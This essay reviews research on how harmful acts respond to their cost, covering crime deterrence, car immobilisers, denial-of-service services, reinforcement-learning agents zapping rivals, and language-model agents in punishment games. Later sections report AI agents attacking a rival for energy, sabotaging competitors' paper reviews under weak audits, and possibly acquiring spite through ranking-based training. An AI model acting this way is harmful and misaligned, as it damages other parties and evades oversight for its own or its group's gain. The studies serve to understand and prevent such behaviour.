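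Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to how severe sentences are. The result for jobs fits Becker's condition well, because a person with a better job gives up more by spending time on crime.

These findings suggest that calculating the harm-to-cost ratio by multiplying the probability of a penalty by its size gives too much weight to severe but unlikely penalties. Two crimes with the same calculated ratio can attract very different numbers of offenders if the burden on the offender is mostly effort for one and mostly a small risk of a long sentence for the other.

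### Making crimes harder to commit

Situational crime prevention, which the criminologist Ronald Clarke developed from the late 1970s, changes places and products so that crimes take more effort, carry more risk or bring less reward. A good lock adds effort for everyone who tries to get past it, while a prison sentence punishes only the few offenders whom courts convict.

The usual objection is displacement, the idea that offenders who find one crime too difficult will switch to another target, place or method. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) describes an accidental test of this idea, a change in West German traffic law under which police began in 1980 to fine motorcyclists without helmets on the spot. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse was then likely to be stopped unless he had a helmet with him. Motorcycle thefts fell from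 about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 in that time, so at most a small share of the would-be motorcycle thieves can have switched to cars.

Displacement happens in other cases. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention and found some displacement in about a quarter of the comparisons that could have revealed it. In about as many comparisons, crime also fell among targets the measure didn't protect.

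### Compulsory engine immobilisers

Car security is a particularly useful test because a better lock makes a car harder to steal without changing the owner's loss or the car's value. An engine immobiliser electronically prevents a car from starting without the right key. This defeats hot-wiring, once a common way of stealing cars. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998.

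*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) measured the effect of engine immobilizers on car theft in the Netherlands by following thefts of 24 car models between 1995 and 2008. Manufacturers made the device standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so the researchers could separate its effect from those of a car's age, model and year of manufacture, and from the general trend in theft.

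One study found that an immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. Thefts of older cars without one rose by about 26%, although this estimate is imprecise. Thieves couldn't see the device, but they could guess from the number plate or the design whether a car was too old to have one.

The total effect depends on how many cars have immobilisers. If both percentages stayed the same, theft would be 23% lower when half of all cars had them and 62% lower when nine in ten did. A British Home Office study comparing several countries found a similar pattern. As Russell Webster summarises it, immobilisers had little effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, but car theft fell steeply once most cars had them.

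In *The engine immobiliser* (2015), the published version of the Dutch research, van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the device reduced car theft by 40% overall, after accounting for the shift of thefts to older cars. Preventing one theft required fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700, which they considered much less than the cost of a theft to society.

Some thieves switched to stealing keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms, or took the whole car on a truck. These methods take more time and involve more risk than hot-wiring. Carjacking remained very rare. About ten years after the device was introduced, some thieves learned to bypass it electronically, but this required preparation and technical knowledge. Motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, so there was no sign that car thieves had moved to motorcycles in large numbers.

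### When stealing a car became easier

Some Hyundai and Kia cars in the United States became easier to steal even though the cars hadn't changed. Only 26% of the two companies' 2015 models came with immobilisers as standard, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models, but before 2020 insurance claims for theft of Hyundai and Kia cars were close to the national average. Then people posted videos on social media that showed how to steal the models that lacked immobilisers.

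*Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2025) attributes the rise in thefts partly to these videos. Theft claims for the most vulnerable cars sometimes exceeded 37 a year per 1,000 insured cars, while the average for all makes stayed below three.

Some of these cars had been on the road since 2011, so an easy way to steal them had existed for years, but thefts rose sharply only after many people learned about it. An action with a very high harm-to-cost ratio can cause little total harm while few people know how to do it, because learning how is part of the cost.

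In February 2023, the two companies started to offer a free software upgrade that stops the engine from starting unless a key is in the ignition. It came with a window sticker to warn thieves. According to Automotive Dive, a trade publication, almost 4 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias were eligible. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared upgraded cars with eligible cars that had not had the upgrade, allowing for differences in the model, the location and the driver:

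| Type of insurance claim | Difference for upgraded cars |
|---|---|
| All theft, including parts and contents | −46% |
| Theft of the whole car | −52% |
| Vandalism | +50% |

Owners chose whether to get the upgrade. Those who did may also have been more careful about where they parked, in which case the software had less effect than these figures suggest.

The increase in vandalism is a form of displacement, from theft to damage. The institute suggests that some thieves damaged upgraded cars by breaking in, then failed to start them. Repairing a car usually costs less than replacing it, so the upgrade probably still reduced total harm, but it would have reduced it further if every thief had noticed the sticker.

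Thefts also fell among cars without the upgrade. By December 2024, theft claims for eligible Hyundais were 71% below their peak, though only 41% of these cars had the new software. If the software cut thefts of those cars by 46%, it would directly account for a fall of only about 19%. Some thieves may have lost interest in the whole brand as more attempts failed, and the trend of stealing these cars may have been fading anyway. The average for all makes remained stable, so there was no obvious surge in thefts of other cars, but a small increase spread over many makes would be hard to detect.

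### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

None of these studies measured what a theft cost the thief. They show what happened when that cost rose or fell by an unknown amount, so they can't show how crime varies with the ratio of harm to cost. Most thieves also steal to get the car or the money rather than to harm the owner, so studies of theft reveal little about people who want to hurt somebody.

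The market for denial-of-service attacks comes closer to the laboratory experiments, because sellers post their prices and many buyers gain little beyond harming the victim. A denial-of-service attack sends a website or internet connection so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters carry out these attacks for paying customers, who need no technical skill. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual price at a few tens of dollars a month.

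A British court case gives a rough idea of the ratio. A young man sentenced in London in 2017 had run a booter as a teenager. Prosecutors said that his customers had launched 1.7 million attacks and that he had earned about £386,000, or 23 pence per attack. The company behind the online game RuneScape was hit by 25,000 of these attacks. It spent about £6 million defending itself against denial-of-service attacks and lost £184,000 in revenue, which together come to nearly £250 for each of the 25,000 attacks.

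These figures imply a ratio of about 1,000, although the true ratio could easily be much lower. Some of the £6 million would have been spent on defence against other attackers, and many victims were probably individuals who lost no more than an evening of gaming. But a customer who has already paid for the month can launch another attack for almost nothing, so the ratio for each additional attack may be higher than the average.

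At a harm-to-cost ratio of 1,000, a spite weight of 0.001 would be enough to make someone attack. Yet the booter service had only about 112,000 registered users worldwide. Most people have never heard of booters, and most of those who have presumably don't want to attack anybody. Those who did attack averaged about 15 attacks each, so cheap attacks did a lot of damage even though few people launched them.

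Collier and colleagues tested whether police action reduced the number of attacks. They used five years of data from decoy servers that record attacks, together with the booters' own statistics, and looked for changes after each intervention:

- Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.
- Closing a single booter reduced attacks, but only briefly.
- When HackForums, a large online forum, closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks.
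- In December 2018, the FBI led an operation that shut down several booters at once and included arrests. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach from late December 2017 to June 2018, paying for search advertisements that told young men looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during this period, while attacks on American targets continued to increase. With only two countries compared, something else may have caused the difference. But the advertisements could plausibly have worked, because they reached people just as they were thinking of buying an attack, and some of them may not have known that it was a crime.

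A larger international operation later closed dozens of booters in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the sites police seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day. All of those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The new sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, but the first wave reduced attacks worldwide by only 20–40%, for at most about six weeks, and the second had hardly any effect.

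A seized booter could reopen almost immediately, and its customers only had to find the new address or choose another seller, so the takedowns made attacks slightly harder to buy for a few weeks. They may have made the business seem riskier for longer, because Vu and colleagues found that users had become more worried about their safety and some operators had left the market.

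## Simulations with learning agents

The designer of a simulation sets every cost and can count every attack, whereas police and car makers raise the cost of a crime by an unknown amount. Since 2017, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and elsewhere have trained small programs, called agents, in simulated worlds where they share a resource and can zap one another with a beam that fines, freezes or removes another agent. Nothing in the program marks zapping as hostile. The agents learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each one starts by acting at random and gradually does more of whatever brought it reward, while the others do the same.

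### Collecting apples on a grid

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a set number of steps. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. A hit gives neither agent points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

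Suppose two agents earn 3 points each if both are peaceful and 1 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent earns more by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both are peaceful than if both are aggressive.

In most laboratory games, a player cooperates or defects by making a single choice, but in a sequential social dilemma the choice is spread over hundreds of small moves, and an agent has to learn to aim and dodge as well as whether to attack. Leibo and colleagues therefore classified whole patterns of behaviour as peaceful or aggressive according to how often the agent fired. They matched trained agents against one another and recorded the scores. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas.

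### What a zap costs and what it takes away

Later games changed how apples grow and what the beam does. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used a larger field in which apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. A patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) kept this rule in a game called Harvest, where the beam fines agents instead of removing them. The paper also introduced Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply.

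Reports often say that the fine is 50 points and that an agent loses 1 point by imposing it. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) confirms these numbers for Cleanup and a version of Harvest, and *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms them for a widely available open-source version of both games. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent can give up the value of one apple to make another agent lose the value of fifty. The harm-to-cost ratio is 50, the same as for the slashed net and far above the ratios in the main experiment on human punishment, which ranged from 1 to 4.

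Other games use quite different values. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries of a given colour ripen faster when more of the field is planted with that colour, so the agents do best if they agree on one. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) describes the original game. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues use a version with a milder beam in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021).

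| Game | Cost to the agent that zaps | Loss to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Time spent aiming | Two hits remove it for a period that the researchers varied |
| Commons game (Perolat and colleagues) | Time spent chasing and aiming | Removal for 25 steps |
| Cleanup and Harvest, with fines | 1 point | 50 points |
| Allelopathic Harvest, original version | Time, and no second zap for 200 steps | Removal for 200 steps |
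| Allelopathic Harvest and a variant of Cleanup (Vinitsky and colleagues) | Time | The first hit freezes it for 25 steps; a second soon afterwards takes 10 points and removes it for 25 steps |

When an agent gives up only time to harm another, we have to estimate the ratio of harm to cost. If an agent spends 5 steps removing a rival for 25 steps, and both normally collect apples at the same speed, the ratio is about 5. If the removal lasts 200 steps, the ratio is about 40. Results from two games with similar names may therefore come from very different ratios.

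### Scarce apples and longer removals

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removal lasted, trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting, and measured how often they fired. The agents fired more often when apples were scarcer and when removals lasted longer. When apples were so plentiful that no agent could collect them all, the agents didn't learn to attack.

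The attacker's private gain explains this better than a higher ratio does. Suppose each agent collects one apple every 5 steps, and removing the rival for 25 steps takes 5 steps. The attacker gives up one apple and the victim loses five, so the ratio is 5 whether apples are scarce or plentiful. If they are scarce, the attacker collects the victim's five apples and comes out four ahead. If they are plentiful, the attacker was already collecting as fast as it could move, so it gains nothing from the victim's absence and ends up one apple behind.

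Doubling the removal time to 50 steps raises the harm to ten apples and the ratio to 10. When apples are scarce, it also raises the attacker's gain from five apples to ten. Because the harm and the gain rise together, we can't tell from the experiment which one the agents responded to. It was almost certainly the gain, as the theory of selfish agents predicts, since apples were their only reward.

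Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. As with the Hyundai and Kia thefts, the cost of doing harm included learning how to do it. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive, probably because firing benefits the agent only later, when the rival is gone.

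### Zapping to keep others out

In the commons game, the agents of Perolat and colleagues went through three stages. At first they found no benefit in zapping and soon almost stopped doing it. After about 900 games, they were so good at collecting apples that they stripped the field bare about halfway through each game, and they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about the 1,500th game, they discovered that removing a rival by zapping it left more apples for themselves. They did this first when apples were scarce and later when apples were more plentiful.

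As the zapping spread, the total harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level. Each removal stopped one agent from eating apples for 25 steps, which gave the field time to regrow. In a version without the beam, the agents often exhausted the field before the end of the game. The zapped agents lost apples, but counting only their losses would leave out the benefit to everyone else.

The agents still zapped more than was good for them as a group. The average score was highest when seven agents didn't zap, but late in training an agent earned more by zapping, no matter how many others zapped.

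When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent took over a small part of the field and kept the others out. It let its own apples grow back and collected more than the rest, who depleted the larger area left to them. On maps where walls divided the field into rooms with one entrance each, all the agents could zap, but the first to learn to guard a room took most of the apples. If one room was richer than the others, its lead lasted. Extra entrances, or no walls at all, removed the advantage. Cheaper exclusion therefore led to more inequality. (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes experiments on a related game, Territory, in which agents claim walls by painting them in their own colour.)

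### Learning to punish

A zap can also discourage overharvesting or free-riding, but selfish agents rarely learn to use it this way because the fee is immediate, while the benefit comes later and is shared with everyone.

Hughes and colleagues trained some agents with a reward that fell when they earned less than others. In a group of five, each point by which another agent was ahead reduced an envious agent's reward as much as losing 1.25 points of its own. Such an agent will give up 1 point to fine another that is only a few points ahead. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to improve the group's results, because it punished the agents that took too many apples. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, but cooperation improved when agents' rewards fell for being ahead of others, which made them more likely to clean.

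Punishment can also teach agents about dangers that they are slow to discover themselves. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world with poisonous berries that caused illness only after a delay. Agents did better when eating the berries was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made agents learn to enforce and obey the rules faster and more reliably, probably because it gave them more violations to punish and therefore more practice. In a 2022 paper on the same subject, Köster and others specified by hand what counted as a violation.

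Vinitsky and colleagues had agents learn the rule from one another. Each agent could see every zap and what the target looked like just before it. From these examples, it learned to predict whether the group would disapprove of a target. It received a bonus for zapping a target when it predicted disapproval and a penalty twice as large when it did not. An agent's colour showed what work it had last done, so free riders were easy to recognise.

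This produced larger harvests, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the Cleanup variant, so the improvement came from a change in when and whom agents zapped. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because chance early behaviour started the habit and punishment kept it going.

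The bonus makes this weak evidence about what agents do when they have to give something up to punish. In the Cleanup variant, the bonus was 1 point, as much as an apple, and zapping itself took no points away. The agents therefore gained by punishing, although, unlike the people who earned bonuses in the experiment with $20 splits, they lost 2 points for a mistaken zap.

### How many punishers a system needs

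A designer who controls some of the agents can program them to punish. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), calculated how many punishers are needed. In their example, two agents who follow the rules earn 2 each. An agent who breaks the rules earns 10 against a rule-follower, 8 more than by following them, and −5 against a punisher, 7 less. If the agent is equally likely to meet any of the others, breaking the rules leaves it worse off on average only when the ratio of punishers to ordinary rule-followers is above 8 to 7.

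Larger punishments require fewer punishers:

| Loss from meeting a punisher | Share of the designer's agents that must punish |
|---|---|
| 7 | more than 53% |
| 16 | more than 33% |
| 80 | more than 9% |

This is Becker's trade-off between frequent mild penalties and rare harsh ones. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that newcomers know about the punishers in advance, so the threat alone deters them. If punishers were rare, a program that learns by trial and error might break the rules many times before it encountered one.

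### More zaps at the same price

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the amount of zapping can change while its cost stays the same. Each agent estimates how valuable a situation is to itself and how valuable it would be in the other agent's place. In cooperative mode, the agent adds a fraction of the second estimate to the first. In hostile mode it subtracts that fraction, which works exactly like the spite weight *s* in the game-theory models. One version of the agent switches to hostile mode for a fixed time when the other agent's behaviour is worse for it than expected.

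They tested these agents in a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares, where a zap lasts five rounds. The opponent was either a copy of the same agent or a selfish agent trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The numbers are zaps by the new agents over the whole of training, averaged over five runs:

| Pairing | Attempted zaps | Successful zaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent with its copy | 11,000 | 3,300 |
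| Cooperative agent with a selfish agent | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| Switching agent with a selfish agent | 60,000 | 12,000 |

Successful zaps nearly quadrupled between the first pairing and the last, even though the rules were the same and hitting the target had become harder. A successful zap took about 3.3 attempts in the first pairing and 5 in the last, so the ratio of harm to cost had, if anything, fallen. The pairings differed in whom the agent faced and how it was programmed to respond. The totals varied widely between runs, with a margin of 5,000 around the 12,000, but the increase is fairly clear.

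The extra zapping brought little benefit. The selfish agent cleaned somewhat more when it faced the switching agent, but their combined score was 16, compared with 18 when the selfish agent faced the cooperative agent and 14 when it faced a copy of itself. These differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. In the simpler prisoner's dilemma, switching worked much better and raised the combined score from 2 to almost the maximum of 6.

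### Varying the fine and its cost

To measure the effect of the ratio properly, a researcher would train the same agents many times while changing only the cost of a zap. Leibo and colleagues changed how long a zap lasted, which affects the harm and the gain but not the cost. The closest comparison comes from simpler simulations in which players copy successful neighbours and don't have to learn to aim.

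*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) simulates players on a large grid, where each belongs to five overlapping groups. It varies the fine and the cost of imposing it separately, in steps of 0.05 of a contribution. When the common project multiplied contributions by 2.5, free riders took over unless the fine passed a critical level. With one type of punisher and a cost of 0.4, that level was about 0.46, a fine-to-cost ratio of about 1.15. Raising the fine from just below this level to just above it abruptly changed the population from one dominated by free riders to one with about 80% punishers. When the cost exceeded about 0.7, punishers could no longer sustain cooperation and free riders took over.

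The outcome depended on where punishers were harsh as well as on the ratio. Some punishers doubled both the fine and the cost in certain groups, which left the ratio unchanged. When they did this in groups where at least half the members were already cooperating, the fine needed to eliminate free riders was 10–20% lower than when they did it in groups where most members were free-riding. Harsh punishment converted neighbours at the edge of a cooperative area, but when punishers were surrounded by free riders, it mostly used up their resources.

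### Whether training can select for spite

All this zapping served some other purpose, such as getting apples or enforcing a rule. A more worrying possibility is that training where harm is cheap produces agents that want to harm others for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes four ways in which this might happen:

- A reputation for spite can make others give in, so agents that have it may score better.
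- Harming others may directly raise an agent's score, as it does when training keeps whichever agent ranks highest.
- An AI system that imitates people may copy their habit of retaliating when it doesn't benefit them.
- A tendency that was useful in training may spread to situations where it is useless or destructive.

The clearest case is ranking, as when a developer trains ten agents in Harvest and copies the one with the best score. Zapping a rival takes 1 point from the agent and 50 from the rival. This improves the agent's lead over the average rival, because the ratio of 50 is well above the threshold of *N* − 1 = 9. If the developer rewarded each agent for its own points, the same zap would only lose the agent 1 point, unless it improved the rival's behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore recommends selecting agents on absolute performance where possible. It also suggests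 replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills.

Competitions between programs can also reward players for harming their opponents. In *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which a player can sometimes secretly take 100 points from an opponent without losing any. A player who wants a high rank would always do it, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

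His solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and competes for rank only within its own, so hurting an opponent can't improve its position. This makes the scores less reliable, because with 40 entrants each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders might also combine the two rankings and declare an overall winner, which would restore the incentive to hurt opponents. Oesterheld thinks the problem is small in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few chances to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, but could be larger in more complex games.

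Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of more than 50 such games, doesn't pit the algorithms it compares directly against each other. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) explains that each test places the agents being tested among unfamiliar agents from a fixed set and averages the tested agents' scores. That average leaves out the unfamiliar agents' losses, so harming them doesn't lower an algorithm's score unless the tested agents also lose points. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the unfamiliar agents' losses separately.

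### Doubts about language models

The simulations don't show that agents learned to value harm. An agent trained where apples are scarce may only have learned to fire when it sees a rival near an apple. A better test would be to move the agent to a field where it gains nothing by firing and see whether it keeps firing, and for how long.

These results may not carry over to language models. The agents in Gathering had two hidden layers of 32 units each and learned only from the game. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so any spite it has could come from there, and a few competitive games later in training may add little. In that case, imitation would matter more than ranking, and filtering the training data might help more than changing the games.

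The Center on Long-Term Risk is unsure that developers can influence this. They would have to predict which motives a training environment produces, and those motives would have to survive in some recognisable form in the finished system. The Center considers both uncertain, but thinks some of the precautions require little enough effort to be worth taking anyway.

An agent with no willingness to harm others could also be exploited. When Morri and colleagues fixed their agent in cooperative mode and had it play the prisoner's dilemma against a selfish agent, it earned 0.7 on average and its opponent earned 3.7. But training may not teach an agent how much punishment is enough. If a threat works perfectly, the agent never carries it out during training, so nothing discourages the agent from making it far too severe.

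### Points and real costs

The points in these games are a reasonable guide to the direction of some effects, such as attacks increasing when removing a rival frees up a scarce resource, but a poor guide to the ratio of harm to cost at which real conflict would start.

In a simulation, a point lost to a fee has exactly the effect that the training procedure gives it. A real fee for using an API comes out of the operator's account, and it influences an AI agent only if the agent's training or instructions make it count. An action can therefore be expensive for a company without deterring its agent. An agent can also be rewarded for an action that earns no money, as when Vinitsky and colleagues added a reward for punishment to their agents' training.

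Early training also exaggerates some costs. Cleanup has nine actions and lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that acts at random zaps about 111 times per game and loses about 111 points in fees, plus any fines from being hit by other agents firing at random. This gives it a strong reason to stop zapping before it can learn what a well-aimed zap might achieve. People and language models don't usually learn the cost of an attack through so much random trial and error.

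The fines are also unlike most real losses. An agent that has lost 500 points can move, collect apples and zap as well as before, whereas a fisherman who has lost his net can't fish. Perolat and colleagues preferred removal to fines partly because removal affects what happens in the game and not only the score. But removal lasts only 25 steps, and the victim then returns unharmed.

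## Experiments with language-model agents

An experimenter can state the attacker's cost in the prompt, the text that describes a situation to a language model and asks for a decision. The model then doesn't have to learn the cost by trial and error. In most of these experiments, an agent is just a language model that reads such a prompt, replies with a choice and then reads what the others did. It is easy to run thousands of these experiments, but few have varied the attacker's cost. In those that did, most models responded less than people do to changes in that cost.

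### Paying to punish

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents built on four language models with 1,017 people. One player divided 30 points between themselves and another player. An observer with 10 points could accept the division or pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. If the divider had kept 20 points, the harm-to-cost ratio was 20 for a fee of 1 and about 2 for a fee of 9.

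People punished less as the fee rose. The models punished more often than people, and the fee generally had less effect on their decisions. GPT-3.5, the oldest of them, punished more when the fee was higher. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, behaved more like people. The models mostly seemed to follow a simple rule of accepting equal splits and punishing all others, even 16 points to 14. When the prompt first asked them to report emotions, they punished more often and the fee mattered less.

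A similar experiment in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also found large differences between models. The GPT models behaved most like people. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfairness at almost any price, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished, regardless of the price or the unfairness.

Even when the ratio of harm to cost is fixed, the rate at which language models punish can range from 4% to 100%. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) let models give up 1 point to remove 5 from a player who had refused to cooperate, and ran each game 100 times. GPT-4o punished in 13% of trials when it was the victim and in 98% when another player was. The reasoning model o1 punished in 4% and 59%, respectively. Gemini-2.0-Flash always punished in both games.

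### A choice of groups with and without punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The members of each group split 1.6 times their total contributions equally. Where sanctions were allowed, an agent could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member, a harm-to-cost ratio of 3, or pay 1 token to give another member 1.

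Each model had five runs, except o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini, which had one each. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same choice of groups.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
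| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The most cooperative models used almost no punishment. All the models used rewards more than punishment, although a token spent on punishment changed the other agent's earnings three times as much as one spent on a reward. The o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed less than the others. Some o1-mini agents explained that contributing nothing maximised their own payoff.

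The same researchers also varied the price of punishment, which makes this the closest test of the ratio in a group of language models:

| Fee and fine | Ratio | Llama-3.3-70B's contribution | o1-mini's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 18.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 18.5 | 3.3 |

The agents' contributions hardly changed, whereas human contributions roughly doubled between ratios of 1 and 3 in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment. But Llama almost never punished at the original price, so there was little punishment for a price change to affect. The o1-mini contributions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.2, and each new price had only one run. The test also measured contributions and not how much punishment the agents bought, so it provides little evidence about whether they would do more harm at a lower price.

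### Punishment that doesn't help

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, to copy the human experiment of Herrmann and colleagues. Each condition had 24 groups of four agents, who played ten rounds with 20 tokens each. A punishment point cost 1 token and removed 3. The option to punish raises final contributions by about 12 tokens in people, but it slightly lowered them at every model size:

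| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

One reason is that the agents often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Antisocial punishment among people is partly revenge, but these agents showed almost no sign of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Some of the models punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

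Teo also kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the name of the sanction in the prompt. Groups of the 14-billion-parameter model ended with contributions of 5.9 tokens with the label "points" and 10.7 with "punishment". Groups of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 16.0 with "fee" and 12.6 with "punishment". Harsher labels did not consistently raise or lower contributions, but changing the label sometimes had a larger effect than adding punishment. Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of the sanction, but the experiment never varied that cost.

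The targeting results changed with the wording too, and Teo treats them as provisional. When the program that read the agents' replies couldn't interpret one, it recorded zero punishment, so the true amount was probably higher.

Stated numbers sometimes affect how agents behave. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents started with assigned strategies and could later switch. When the prompt left the size of punishments to the model, defectors took over by the second iteration. When it stated larger punishments, with ratios of 3 and 6, agents moved to cooperative strategies. Because the prompt specified whom to punish, the experiment shows how agents respond to the threat of punishment, but not whether they punish more when punishing costs them less.

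### Attacks, sabotage and lies

Punishment has a justification, so it reveals little about unprovoked harm. The money-burning game would be a better test, but *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) used it with human players rather than language-model agents. At a harm-to-cost ratio of 5, the players burned the earnings of other people who had relied on a language model.

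Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side in a simulated world without food. Each had 20 units of energy, used at least one unit per step and died when it ran out. An agent could kill the other and take its energy. The prompt said how much energy agents used to move, stay or send messages but gave no figure for attacking, so no finite ratio of harm to cost applies, and the attacker also had a net gain in energy.

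GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. Adding one sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials each. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve.

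*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies sabotage of competitors in a simulated scientific conference. Fifty agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's, and a reviewer could give a rival's paper an unfairly low score. A reviewer who did so had a 1% chance of being audited and then banned from submitting for two rounds, so the expected penalty was 0.02 rounds of submissions. The paper doesn't report the rival's expected loss in the same units, so the ratio of harm to expected penalty is unknown.

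Agents built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 12% of their chances to sabotage. Those told that they belonged to an alliance of five, and should maximise the alliance's acceptances, took 75% of their chances to sabotage outsiders. That goal gave them a reason to sabotage, but alliance members told to count only their own papers still did so at a rate of 39%. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the rate was 26% for members with this selfish goal and 15% for everyone else. A simple program that maximised the same payoffs showed no such effect. Belonging to a group therefore increased sabotage by the language-model agents even when they gained no more by it.

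Other experiments with rivals do not clearly quantify harm. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models competed less aggressively in debates when the judge was fair. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of Cleanup in which a zap freezes a neighbour for five steps, and the harm depends on how many apples the victim would have collected in that time.

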